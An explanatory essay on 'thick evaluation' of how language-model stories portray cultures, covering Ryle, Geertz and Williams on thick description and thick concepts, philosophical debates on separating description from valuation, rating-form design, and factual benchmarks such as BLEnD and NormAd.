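# Thick Evaluation of Cultural Representation in Text Written by Language Models

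## Where the words "thick" and "thin" come from

Thick evaluation assesses an AI system's output by what it means to the people it depicts, using their own knowledge and discussion. Researchers turned to it because a text can get every checkable fact about a place right and still strike people who live there as wrong. In one story from *JuICE* (2026), a set of test material on cultural errors, a character in Bangladesh is in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story, set in Indonesia, mentions jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers connect it with funerals and ceremonies. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in either story, because Bangladesh has coffee shops and Indonesia has jasmine.

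These stories come from language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. To compare models, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. The construct is what they want the score to measure but cannot observe directly. Here it is cultural representation, or how an output portrays a group's places, things, practices, norms and outlook. An annotator is a person who marks or rates outputs, and a span is a stretch of words that an annotator marks, such as the phrase about jasmine. Annotators often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging an output. Because their time is expensive, many researchers also use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that they prompt to assess a model's output. Researchers also need insiders, people with lived experience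 of the community that a text portrays, because neither a rubric nor a judge makes up for missing local knowledge.

The word "thick" came to this field from philosophy, partly through anthropology, and it has two meanings that writers on AI do not always distinguish.

### Ryle's wink

The older meaning comes from Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who wanted to know what Rodin's statue *The Thinker* is doing. The man sits still but is plainly busy with something. In *Thinking and Reflecting*, Ryle (1968) complained that it had become fashionable to identify thought with organised "processions of bits of French or English". He looked instead at how we describe what people do, and in a companion lecture, "The Thinking of Thoughts", he worked through a series of examples of boys winking.

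Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, but only the second boy has communicated anything. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retold this example and listed what makes the second movement a wink: the boy does it deliberately, to a particular person, to convey a particular message, using an existing code, and without the rest of the company knowing. A third boy finds the wink clumsy and parodies it to amuse his friends. His eyelid moves in the same way, but the message is now ridicule, and the joke fails if his friends think he is really winking. If he is unsure of his talent, he may first practise at home before a mirror, in which case he is rehearsing rather than parodying. The original wink might also have been a fake, meant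 to make onlookers suspect a plot, in which case the third boy is parodying a fake wink.

Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelid" the thin description, and it is true of every boy in the series. A thick description of the boy at the mirror is that he is practising how to mock his friend's awkward attempt at a secret signal.

Ryle pictured description as a sandwich with many layers. In *A confusion of tongues*, the philosopher Vincent Descombes (2002) explains that this image commits Ryle to the view that the layers belong to the description, not to the deed. The boy who signals does only one thing when he contracts his eyelid. He does not also wink as a separate act, the way a visitor might greet his aunt and also pat her dog. The upper layers also need a lower layer to rest on. An officer cannot order a soldier just to obey. He has to name an action, such as lowering his arms,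 and the soldier obeys by doing it.

The order of the layers matters as well. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to dig a hole and the soldier digs it fast. Descombes would write this as RAPIDLY (by command [dig]). If the officer's order was to dig fast, it becomes BY COMMAND (rapidly [dig]). An observer would see no difference, but the soldier chose to dig fast in the first case and was ordered to in the second. Both are descriptions, and either could be false. For Ryle, adding a layer does not mean adding an opinion. Descombes points out that "the child eats his soup reluctantly" is no less descriptive than "the child eats his soup".

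### Geertz and the sheep raid

The boys in Ryle's example all know the same codes, and so does the philosopher watching them. Geertz applied the phrase "thick description" to situations where the people being observed don't share the same codes and the observer doesn't know them all. He used it for the work of ethnographers, the anthropologists who live among a group of people and write about them, and illustrated it with a story that an informant in Morocco told him in 1968 about events in 1912.

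The French army had just arrived in the highlands and outlawed the *mezrag*, a trade pact under which a local sheikh protected a merchant. Cohen, a Jewish trader who spoke fluent Berber, was staying in the Marmusha area when men from another Berber tribe robbed him and killed two visiting traders. He escaped through a window and went to the French fort to ask to collect his *'ar*, an indemnity of four or five times the value of the stolen goods. The captain could not officially allow this because the pact was illegal and the tribe was in open rebellion. He gave verbal permission instead and told Cohen that he went at his own risk.

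Cohen, the sheikh and a small armed party then rode into rebel country, captured the tribe's shepherd and drove off its herds. The owners chased them with rifles, saw who the thieves were, and decided to talk. After long negotiation on the plain, the two sides agreed on five hundred sheep as damages. Cohen walked out alone among the animals in his black gown and slippers and picked the best ones. When he brought them back, the French did not believe his account. They took him for a rebel spy, put him in prison and kept the sheep. After his release, he complained to the colonel in charge of the region, who replied that it was not his problem.

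A thin description of the raid would say only that armed men chased some animals out of a pasture. The people involved understood it in different ways. The tribe that lost the herds could recognise the theft as a demand for compensation, so it negotiated instead of fighting. Cohen saw the sheep he drove home as payment of a debt, while the soldiers at the fort saw a man returning from enemy territory with enemy sheep. Geertz begins by separating three frames of interpretation, Jewish, Berber and French, and then asks how their meeting then and there turned an old procedure into a farce.

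Thick description rests on Geertz's view of culture as "webs of significance" that human beings have themselves spun. He thought that studying culture was a search for meaning, not for laws, and he insisted that this meaning is public. A rival school of anthropologists placed culture in people's minds, as whatever a person has to know or believe in order to behave acceptably. Geertz answered that nobody would identify a Beethoven quartet with the skill of playing it or with the listeners' understanding of it, even though performing it requires the skill. Likewise, making a trade pact in Morocco requires people to cut a lamb's throat while chanting Quranic Arabic before the men of the tribe, but the pact is neither the cutting nor anybody's wish to trade. The pact was real enough that the sheikh had earlier executed seven of his own kinsmen after the theft of one nearly worthless sheepskin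 from Cohen.

If Geertz is right about this, an Indonesian reader who objects to the jasmine is making a claim about what the scent means among Indonesians, as well as expressing a personal dislike. Other Indonesians can confirm or dispute that claim. A list of customs could not replace such readers, though. Geertz stressed that the code did not determine what anyone did in 1912. The sheikh could have turned Cohen away, the rebel tribe could have fought, and the French could have let Cohen keep his sheep.

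Outsiders also have only indirect access to the meaning. Geertz described ethnographers' data as their own constructions of other people's constructions of what those people are doing. He wrote that only a member of the culture can give a first-order interpretation, and that everything an anthropologist writes is of the second order or higher. He added in a footnote that informants habitually make second-order interpretations too. Annotators can do the same. When an insider winces at a sentence and then explains the wince to a researcher, the explanation is a second-order interpretation, distinct from the reaction itself.

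Geertz changed Ryle's idea when he borrowed it. On Descombes's reading, Ryle's thick description always rests on a thin one, whereas Geertz held that ethnography is thick at every level, with no layer of plain fact beneath the interpretations. Someone evaluating a story could follow Ryle and check its facts before asking what they mean, but a follower of Geertz would doubt that the facts can ever be checked without interpretation. For example, a checker who starts with the seemingly safe "The character drank coffee" and goes on to write that he "stopped at his usual place" has already assumed something about where such a man usually stops.

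### Williams's thick concepts

The second meaning of "thick" comes from the moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include treachery, brutality, courage and gratitude. On his account, such concepts are "guided by the world", because whether an act was treacherous depends on what happened. They are also "action-guiding", because the fact that an act would be treacherous often gives someone a reason not to do it.

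*Thick Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a speaker who calls Jane courageous evaluates her positively and also describes her as willing to face risk. "Rude" also both describes and evaluates. The philosopher Philippa Foot linked it to causing offence by indicating a lack of respect, and a person who calls a remark rude normally condemns it as well. "Bad" and "right" describe almost nothing. Someone who calls a remark bad disapproves of it, but the remark might have been rude, false, badly timed or dull. Philosophers call "bad", "right", "good" and "ought" thin concepts. Williams did not use the label "thin" in the book, as Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) notes. He wrote instead of the most general and abstract ethical concepts.

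R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher whose theory Williams was attacking, drew the distinction before it had this name. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he divided "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words, and in 1997 he matched the first group to thin terms and the second to thick ones.

Williams wrote that thick concepts *often* provide reasons for action, but Kirchin argues that even this qualified claim fits aesthetic words poorly. A person can call an outfit glamorous without intending to wear it or to get anyone else to. The same is true of much of what readers say about stories. "Clichéd" and "tender" describe a story and convey a favourable or unfavourable view of it, but a reader who uses them may not want anybody to do anything. So the mixture of description with approval or disapproval is the part of Williams's account that best applies to judging texts. Philosophers usually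 call the approval or disapproval "evaluation", but AI researchers use that word for testing a model, so "valuation" is a safer name for it.

### Two meanings of "thick", and two of "thin"

A thick description, unlike a thick concept, need not include any evaluation. One can say that a boy winked to warn his friend about the teacher, or that Cohen drove home his *'ar*, without approving or disapproving of either. Someone who calls the wink sly or the captain cowardly is using a thick concept, which describes what the person did and also judges him.

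| Term | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thin description | The observable movement, without its meaning | "He contracted his right eyelid." |
| Thick description | The movement together with its meaning for the people involved | "He winked to warn his friend that the teacher was coming." |
| Thin concept | A valuation with little or no description | "That was wrong." |
| Thick concept | A description and a valuation together | "That was rude." |

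The word "thin" is more confusing than "thick" because its two meanings are nearly opposite. A thin description in Ryle's sense contains only description, whereas a thin concept, such as "bad", has almost no descriptive content. An annotator who writes "the story mentions jasmine" has given a thin description, and the remedy is to ask what jasmine means in the story. If the comment is only "bad", it uses a thin concept, and the annotator needs to say what the passage is like. Some writers also call purely descriptive words such as "red" and "grass" thin, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a warning about this usage.

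The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* says Williams "seems to have drawn" his label from the thick description of Ryle and Geertz. Williams knew Ryle's late work, since he reviewed a posthumous volume of Ryle's papers on Rodin's *Penseur* in the London Review of Books, under the title *Ryle remembered*. This makes the borrowing likely but doesn't prove it.

Thick concepts and thick descriptions also overlap somewhat in substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many thick concepts have culturally specific content. "Chaste" belongs to a particular kind of sexual morality and "noble" to a culture of honour, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have separate concepts of it. Explaining such a word to an outsider would require describing the way of life in which it is used, which is close to what Geertz asked of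 ethnographers. Kirchin compares the two notions at length in *Thick Concepts and Thick Descriptions* (2013). In his later book, he considers whether thick concepts are just one kind of thick description, and he thinks this is partly right but too simple.

### How both meanings entered AI evaluation

Kirchin, a philosopher, had already used the phrase "thick evaluation" in a title in 2017. He meant that "kind" and "cruel" are as fully evaluative as "good", only more specific. The phrase took on its present sense in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which studied how people in South Asia judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. Qadri and colleagues criticized methods they called thin, such as scoring the statistical similarity between a generated image and a reference image. They argued that such methods can assess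 the visible contents of a picture, but not necessarily the social signals in it.

Qadri and colleagues traced their use of "thick" to Ryle's example of the wink, to Geertz, and to later anthropologists, but not to Williams. They also cited the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who has called for "thick alignment" of AI systems with human values. Anthropology also gave them some respect for thin description, and they cited John Jackson's view that it gives an inquiry its empirical baseline. They wanted thick and thin evaluations to exist side by side.

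A year later, the other meaning appeared in *JuICE*, whose review of earlier work describes the framework of Qadri and colleagues as drawing on "the philosophical notion of thick concepts", which blend descriptive and normative judgements. The next section describes the framework as an extension of Geertz's thick description, which is the historically correct account.

Still, the first account has some basis, because evaluators ask people to make judgments. Geertz wanted to know what a sheep raid meant and did not need to grade it, but an annotator has to decide whether something is an error. The complaint about the jasmine combines a thick description, that the scent suggests funerals in Indonesia, with a valuation, that the story is worse for ignoring this. An annotator who calls the passage "tone-deaf" expresses both at once, using a thick concept in Williams's sense. Qadri and colleagues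 set up something similar when they asked participants whether each image was a "good" representation and deliberately left "good", a thin concept, undefined. Participants responded with many finer distinctions than accuracy alone.

Distinguishing the meanings helps most when annotators disagree. Suppose two Indonesian readers disagree about the jasmine. One may never have connected the scent with funerals, perhaps because she grew up in a different region. The dispute is then over what jasmine means and to whom, and more conversations with Indonesians could help settle it. Or both may connect the scent with funerals, and one may like the story better for that association.

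## Whether a rater can separate description from valuation

Readers may disagree about what the jasmine means or about whether it spoils the story, and a researcher can tell which only if the rating form lets readers say. A form might have a single question with a thick term in it, such as "Is this passage romanticised?", or it might have one question about what the passage is like and another about whether that is a fault.

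In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people in India to point out misrepresentations of their cultures in stories written by a language model. In one story, "the streets of Pune were adorned with colorful decorations" for a single wedding, and the whole city was abuzz. A participant asked, "Why is the [entire] city abuzz for one person's wedding?", and wondered how rich the person was. Bhagat and colleagues discuss the passage as an overly romanticised depiction and put it under "Unlikely Scenarios", although their summary of the categories lists "romanticized tropes" under "Clichés". The choice of label matters because an unlikely scenario would hardly ever happen in Pune, whereas a cliché can be accurate. The participant's comment is about likelihood. It doesn't include the word "romanticised", and it only hints that the decorations make the story worse.

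Suppose three raters from Pune read the story. Asha and Nikhil agree that no ordinary family could get the whole city to celebrate. Asha thinks the passage gives readers a false picture of Pune, which she counts as a fault. Nikhil thinks a wedding story should be exaggerated, and he enjoys the passage. Meera has seen streets full of lights in the wedding season and notices no exaggeration.

| Rater | "Is this passage romanticised?" | "Does it exaggerate the splendour?" | "Is that a fault?" |
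|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nikhil | No, or a reluctant yes | Yes | No |
| Meera | No | No | (does not arise) |

Nikhil has no good answer to the single question. If he says no, the researcher will group him with Meera, although he agrees with Asha about what the passage depicts. If he says yes, the researcher will count a second complaint, but he doesn't have one. Asking the pair of questions lets the researcher distinguish all three raters.

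However, replacing "romanticised" with a description and a verdict assumes that the two together amount to what Asha means by the word. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether any thick concept can be separated in this way.

### McDowell's outsider

The philosopher John McDowell made the best-known argument that description cannot be separated from valuation. His 1981 argument opposed non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and do not state facts. A non-cognitivist has to divide "courageous" into a factual part and an attitude, so McDowell asked whether someone could learn the factual part alone.

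McDowell imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to know which actions its members will call by that name. In a passage quoted in *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009), he allows that the outsider need not share the members' admiration for these actions, but denies that she could predict their use of the word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "chaste" as its example. Someone who saw no point in the sexual morality behind this word would have to learn it only as a pattern of behaviour, and then apply it to behaviour that she had never heard the insiders discuss. Williams, who endorsed the argument, thought that even an anthropologist would have to grasp the point of the word in imagination.

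The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in steps. A term's extension is the set of things it applies to.

1. Suppose that a thick concept comes apart into a valuation and a non-evaluative description with the same extension as the concept. Then a person could master the extension without understanding the valuation.
2. Nobody could master the extension without understanding the valuation.
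3. Therefore, the concept does not come apart into a valuation and a description with the same extension.

To "master" the extension, the outsider has to get new cases right and recognise her own mistakes, so memorising what insiders have said isn't enough. The complaints that Bhagat and colleagues collected suggest how hard this could be. An outsider who had studied the objection to the decorations in Pune might not foresee another participant's objection to a street performer playing the sitar.

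Many of McDowell's followers explain why she would fail with a thesis called shapelessness, which says that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things an evaluative term applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives an illustration from the philosopher Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease somebody who is easily hurt, or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations. A doctor who performs a spinal tap causes pain but is not cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts share and the spinal tap lacks without using the concept of cruelty.

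Shapelessness is a claim about what words pick out, as well as what they mean. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, but chemists discovered that they pick out the same stuff. If shapelessness is true, nobody will ever discover a value-free description that picks out the same things as "cruel". It would also mean that no set of questions about street decorations, crowds and expense could reproduce Asha's use of "romanticised".

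Hare, whose theory was one of McDowell's targets, did not accept that the outsider must fail. He thought that a speaker could mute the valuation in a thick term by putting it in scare quotes or using a certain tone of voice. This leaves a neutral concept with the same extension, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "des-chaste". An outsider who had this concept could compare new cases with old ones and predict what the insiders would say. Perhaps only a person who already understands "chaste" could mute it, but there may be other ways to acquire the neutral concept. McDowell's followers reply that the similarities between the cases are themselves evaluative, so the outsider would not see them. Each side relies on what the other denies. Shapelessness would explain the outsider's failure, but this gives Hare no reason to accept it, since he doesn't believe that she fails.

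Pekka Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia gives another reason for caution about Little's example. He points out that we may also be unable to say what pains have in common, across all the creatures that feel them, without using the concept of pain. If "pain" is a descriptive term, as he takes it to be, then the lack of a neutral list for "cruel" doesn't show that what cruel acts have in common is a valuation.

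### How separabilists answer

Separabilists think that the description and valuation in a thick concept are distinct parts, and inseparabilists deny this. Williams, Hilary Putnam and Kirchin are inseparabilists, and many writers have taken McDowell's argument to support their view. The argument rules out a neutral description with exactly the same extension as the thick concept. But this refutes separabilism only if separabilists have to supply such a description, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly controversial.

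The simplest separabilist analysis has the form "x is D, and is good (or bad) for being D", where D is a description. Elstein and Hurka think that this form suits an insult such as "Kraut", which means "German" with contempt added, and which anyone can apply correctly without feeling the contempt. They concede that Hare and other non-cognitivists proposed analyses of this form for words like "courageous", and that McDowell's argument defeats them, but they think that separabilists have better analyses available.

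Stephan Burton had offered an alternative in 1992. On his analysis, a thick term means "x is E in virtue of some particular instance of D", where E is an evaluative word and D is a description. To call an act courageous is to say that it is good, at least in one respect, in virtue of a particular instance of standing firm at great personal risk. The words "particular instance" matter because not every instance of D has to be E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with "selfish", where D is giving oneself priority over others. If you take a benefit for yourself when you could have given the same benefit to each of two other people, you may not count as selfish, but you may if you could have given it to each of seven. Both acts are instances of giving oneself priority, so an outsider who could recognise every such instance would still not know which ones to call selfish, even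 though the analysis separates the description from the evaluation.

Burton still has to say which further details count. If we can pick them out only by asking whether the act is selfish, the analysis is circular.

Elstein and Hurka try to avoid this by writing the missing information into the definition as a gap that a valuation has to fill. They offer two patterns. In one of them, the description gives only the general type of feature that matters. "x is distributively just" means roughly that:

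- x is good;
- x has certain features, which the definition leaves open, and which belong to it as a distribution;
- these features make any distribution that has them good.

The descriptive part of "distributively just" limits the term to distributions, so a person who applies it to helping a stranger has misused it. But the definition doesn't settle whether a just distribution is an equal one or one that rewards merit. An egalitarian and a believer in merit can therefore disagree about a single concept, whereas on the simplest analysis they would be using two different ones. An outsider who knows only the descriptive part can't tell which distributions a community will call just, because she doesn't know which features its members think make a distribution good.

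The inseparabilist Jonathan Dancy had already objected to an earlier proposal of this kind. He said that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part could always stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that it could. But the descriptive part of "distributively just" would then apply to all distributions, including unjust ones, so its extension would differ from that of the full term.

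Their other pattern is for virtues and vices, and it has a further valuation inside the description. "Act x is courageous" means roughly that:

- x is good;
- the agent in x accepts harm to himself, or the risk of it, to achieve goods that outweigh the harm;
- this property makes any act good.

The word "goods" is a valuation of the agent's aim, separate from the valuation of the act. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because the survival of Greek civilisation was worth more than the evil of their deaths. A man who risks his life to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. Suppose a woman gives up her career in a symbolic protest that will achieve nothing else. People who think symbolic acts have value in themselves may call her courageous, while others will call her foolhardy. To predict what a community will say about her, an outsider has to know what its members think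 is worth achieving.

Both patterns let a separabilist agree with McDowell that the outsider fails. She fails because she doesn't know what the community values, which is compatible with the description and the valuation being separate parts. So inseparability does not follow from his argument. Elstein and Hurka add that they have answered only one argument and have not proved that thick concepts can be separated into description and valuation.

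Inseparabilists also need to explain how one concept can describe and evaluate without having two parts. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas argue that "brutal" relates to "bad" as "red" relates to "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but nobody can define it as "coloured" plus another feature, unless that feature is redness. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises several doubts about the comparison, including that an act can be both brutal and selfish, while nothing can be red and yellow all over. Red things are also always coloured, but rude acts aren't always bad, because rudeness is sometimes appropriate.

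Separabilism makes thick terms easy to criticise, an advantage that matters for rating forms. Simon Blackburn's example is "cute" applied to adult women. He says that people who use it respond with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and that we could not object to this response if we could not separate it from the appearance. Inseparabilists can reply that "cute" still implies something about appearance in general, which leaves room to say that no such appearance deserves admiration in an adult. A rater who agrees that the wedding story is exaggerated but rejects the complaint about it makes the same kind of criticism.

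The separabilist replies, however, give only limited support to the pair of questions about Pune. If "romanticised" fits the pattern for "distributively just", it means roughly that the passage is bad and has certain unspecified features, concerning how it makes its subject look finer than it is, that make any passage bad. "Does it exaggerate the splendour?" covers only the general type of feature. A rater might find the joke laboured in a satire about a vain family that shuts down half of Pune for a wedding. She would answer yes to both questions, although nobody would call the satire romanticised. So even if separabilists are right, two yes answers don't amount to the thick judgement. A researcher who wants to recover it should also ask what about the exaggeration makes it a fault, which is roughly the information that Burton's "in virtue of" requires.

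The descriptive question also contains valuations. "Splendour" is a favourable word, and "exaggerate" often suggests a failing. A plainer question would be "Would people decorate streets across Pune for one family's wedding?" Asha and Nikhil could both say no without judging the story.

### From "rude" to "lewd"

A question about fault would be redundant if the valuation followed from the description. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that for some thick terms it does. She was arguing against the doctrine, usually traced to David Hume, that no purely descriptive premises entail a valuation. According to Foot, it would be inconsistent to accept that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. Since "rude" expresses condemnation, just as "bad" does, the description entails a valuation.

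Hare replied that the same reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to an insult. A native of Germany counts as a "Kraut" by Foot's standards, and since that is a term of contempt, anyone who knows where he was born has to despise him. Hare thought that people who reject the contempt will use a neutral word instead, and that they could in principle do the same for "rude", even if English has no such word.

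Some philosophers doubt that insults work in the same way as thick terms, but the reply doesn't depend on them. It can use objectionable thick terms, which convey values that the speaker rejects. Many people regard "lewd" and "chaste" in this way because they reject the sexual morality behind them. Atheists may say the same of "blasphemous". If Foot's reasoning held for "lewd", it would run as follows:

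- The dance was an overt sexual display.
- So it was lewd.
- So it was bad in a certain way.

A person can accept the description of the dance and deny that it was bad in any way without contradiction. One of the steps must therefore be flawed, and the argument about "rude" has the same flaw.

Foot has a partial defence, which is that a word can be true of something even when people refuse to use it. Someone who hates the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum" is still eating a prune. The dance may likewise be lewd even if some of the audience would never say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that it is unclear whether the reply refutes Foot's inference. But even if the inference is valid, some people accept the description and reject the valuation, and a rating form has to allow for them.

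Suppose that a generated wedding story includes the dance, and raters must answer the question "Is this scene lewd?" A rater who objects to the word "lewd" can't answer properly, because "yes" would condemn the dance and "no" would suggest that it was modest. Separate questions for description and valuation would let her say that the dance was openly sexual and that she sees no fault in it. Nikhil has a milder version of this problem with the word "romanticised".

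### Whether the valuation is part of the meaning

Her problem begins with the question itself. Väyrynen uses this kind of reluctance as evidence about where the valuation comes from. People who object to "chaste" don't want to say "Isolde is chaste", but they also don't want to say that she isn't, ask whether she is, or say that if she is chaste, so is Tristan. None of these other sentences states that Isolde is chaste. If the approval were part of what "chaste" states about a person, these sentences wouldn't convey it, but they do.

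He adds that speakers can sometimes set the valuation aside. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, due to Matti Eklund, a person who enjoyed a carnival complains that it wasn't lewd and adds, "I hope it'll be lewd next year." The speaker seems to be using the word literally and is plainly not condemning lewdness. Väyrynen concludes that the valuation belongs to the use of thick terms and not to their meaning. Listeners normally make it a background assumption because they know that people who use "lewd" mostly disapprove of what it describes. The valuation is usually "not at issue", but it becomes the topic when somebody challenges it.

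Most philosophers in the debate think instead that the valuation is part of the meaning. They can point out that it sounds odd to call something cruel and then deny that it is bad in any way. They also have explanations for the evidence about "chaste". Brent Kyle, for example, suggests that someone who rejects the approval will think that nothing is chaste, and so has no reason to treat whether Isolde is chaste as an open question.

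Until recently both sides relied on their own sense of which sentences sounded acceptable. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran what they describe as the first experiment on the matter. They recruited native English speakers online and analysed answers from 779 of them, after excluding 89 who failed a training round. Each participant read sentences in which a speaker called Sally said something and then took back part of its message, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". Participants rated whether Sally contradicted herself on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

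The experiment used six negative thick terms, such as "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, such as "honest" and "generous". Some participants saw them applied to a person's behaviour and others to a person's character. For comparison, other participants saw sentences in which Sally took back part of a word's meaning, for instance by calling something a couch and adding that she wasn't saying it was furniture. Another group saw her take back a conversational implicature, which is something a remark suggests without stating. For example, "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that Zoe left a few, but a speaker can add that she may have eaten them all.

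| What Sally takes back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning ("couch") | 7.33 |
| Valuation in a negative term, behaviour | 7.29 |
| Valuation in a negative term, character | 7.21 |
| Valuation in a positive term, character | 6.22 |
| Valuation in a positive term, behaviour | 5.98 |
| Implicature that arises in most contexts ("some") | 3.04 |
| Implicature that depends on the context | 2.70 |

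When Willemsen and Reuter combined the positive and negative terms, the means were 6.64 for behaviour and 6.72 for character. Both were significantly below the mean for part of a word's meaning, but only by 0.69 and 0.61 points, and both were at least 3.6 points above the means for implicatures. The result counts against the view that the valuation is an ordinary conversational implicature, and Willemsen and Reuter take it as support for the view that the valuation is part of the word's meaning.

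None of the theorists had predicted the difference between positive and negative terms, but Willemsen and Reuter predicted it before collecting their data. For behaviour, the average rating was 8.05 for "cruel" and 5.12 for "honest". Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily think of someone who is too honest, but not of someone who is cruel for good reasons. Another possibility is that listeners are less willing to let a speaker take back a negative remark because it can damage a reputation. In that case, the high ratings for negative terms would partly reflect disapproval of Sally rather than the meaning of the words.

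The experiment bears less on Väyrynen's own view. Willemsen and Reuter attribute to him the claim that the valuation is a conversational implicature, but in the 2025 revision of his encyclopedia entry he denies this because a speaker can't directly cancel the valuation. He expects sentences like Sally's to sound bad. His evidence comes from less direct ways of setting the valuation aside, as in the carnival example, and the experiment included none of these. His case also rests mainly on objectionable terms, which Willemsen and Reuter tried to avoid by leaving out terms from religion and sexual morality.

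They tested only ethical terms, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to "romanticised". Still, the results are a reason to word questions carefully. If a form asks "Is this passage romanticised?" and then "Is that a fault?", Nikhil would answer yes and then no, which is much like calling Amy rude and denying that this is negative. Raters may avoid that combination because it sounds contradictory, and the researcher would then underestimate how often they disagree about value. The risk is probably smaller for a positive term such as "charming". Asking the descriptive question in plainer words lowers it for both positive and negative terms.

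"Is that a fault?" is ambiguous too. A rater may think that the decorations are bad in one respect, because they misrepresent Pune, but that they improve the story overall. Separabilists and inseparabilists can both accept that a rater might hold both judgments, since using a thick term need not mean giving a final verdict. The question on the form should specify either the one respect or the whole story.

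### Real weddings

Some words have a descriptive sense and an evaluative sense, and either can apply without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of such a "dual-character" concept is "artist". A person who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but a critic may deny that she is a true artist because her work doesn't live up to what art should be. Another person may meet the critic's standard without ever selling anything. Some philosophers say that "artist" expresses one concept with two dimensions, and others say that it is a word with two meanings.

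"A real Punjabi wedding" seems to work similarly. A rater who says that the wedding in a story isn't one may mean that it lacks the usual rites, or that it has the rites but lacks their spirit. The word "real" may push raters towards the evaluative sense. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, found that "truly" and "really" frequently highlight the evaluative dimension of adjectives, though the pattern may differ for nouns such as "wedding". A form that asks whether a wedding is "real" or "authentic" should therefore specify the intended sense.

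### Outsiders with a list of features

Researchers often can't find enough insiders, so they could give outsiders a list of features to look for instead. For the Pune story, the list might include decorations far beyond the wedding venue and excitement among people who don't know the couple. If the next story is set in a small village where everybody turns out for a wedding and hangs up lights, an outsider with the list would mark this passage, but insiders might find it ordinary.

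If Hare is right, the outsider can improve her list by adding the size of the place, and then whatever she learns from each later mistake, until she matches the insiders on new stories. If McDowell is right and "romanticised" is shapeless, she will go on making mistakes however long her list gets. She has to try instead to understand what the insiders find objectionable in such passages, although she doesn't have to object to them herself.

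On Elstein and Hurka's account, she also fails with the list alone, because she needs to know which kinds of embellishment the insiders consider bad, and perhaps what they think a wedding story is for. With that information she should be able to predict the insiders' answers. Burton would add that she needs the details of each case, since the same embellishment may be a fault in one story and harmless in another.

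Väyrynen can accept that the outsider fails but deny that the valuation is the reason. How offensive a remark has to be to count as rude may vary with context, and many non-evaluative terms vary in the same way. For example, whether a treatment counts as painful can depend on how intense the pain is or how long it lasts, whichever matters at the time. If this is the outsider's difficulty, she needs to learn how insiders adjust the term to its context, and she should have similar trouble with some purely descriptive words.

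If outsiders failed with the list, that alone would not show who is right, because the list might just be a poor one. A more informative test would compare three groups of outsiders on stories they had not seen. One group would get only the list, another would also learn what the insiders value, and the third would get extra information about context instead. Willemsen and Reuter's results can't replace this test, because their participants judged contradictions and did not sort new cases. Until someone runs it, a researcher who relies on a list should at least compare outsiders' answers with insiders' answers on stories that were not used to write the list.

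## When a factual or survey test is enough

An evaluator who cannot find enough insiders to act as raters may instead use a thin evaluation, a test with answers fixed in advance. The evaluator asks the model questions, or runs a program over its text, and compares the results with an answer key, a survey or a database. Most evaluations of how models handle culture work this way. It is also the best method available for checking some of the claims in a story.

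### Four kinds of thin test

The most direct method is to quiz the model about everyday life. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 500 question templates about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They put each question to about five people in each of 16 countries and regions, and accepted up to three answers from each person. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer from the place the question is about. In a multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most popular local answer and the wrong options are answers from other places.

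The 2024 scores are out of date, but Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the test to 33 language-culture pairs and invited other teams to compete. On the new material, the top-ranked short-answer system averaged 59.5%, and the top-ranked multiple-choice system averaged 94.8%. The top short-answer system scored 82.2% on Singapore in English but only 32% on Morocco in Arabic.

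Other researchers ask a model whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn etiquette rules from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, into about 2,600 short scenarios for 75 countries. In one scenario for Egypt, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer is "no", because the scenario is based on a rule that guests should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Some prompts include the rule, some give the country with a general value such as respect for the host's effort, and some give only the country.

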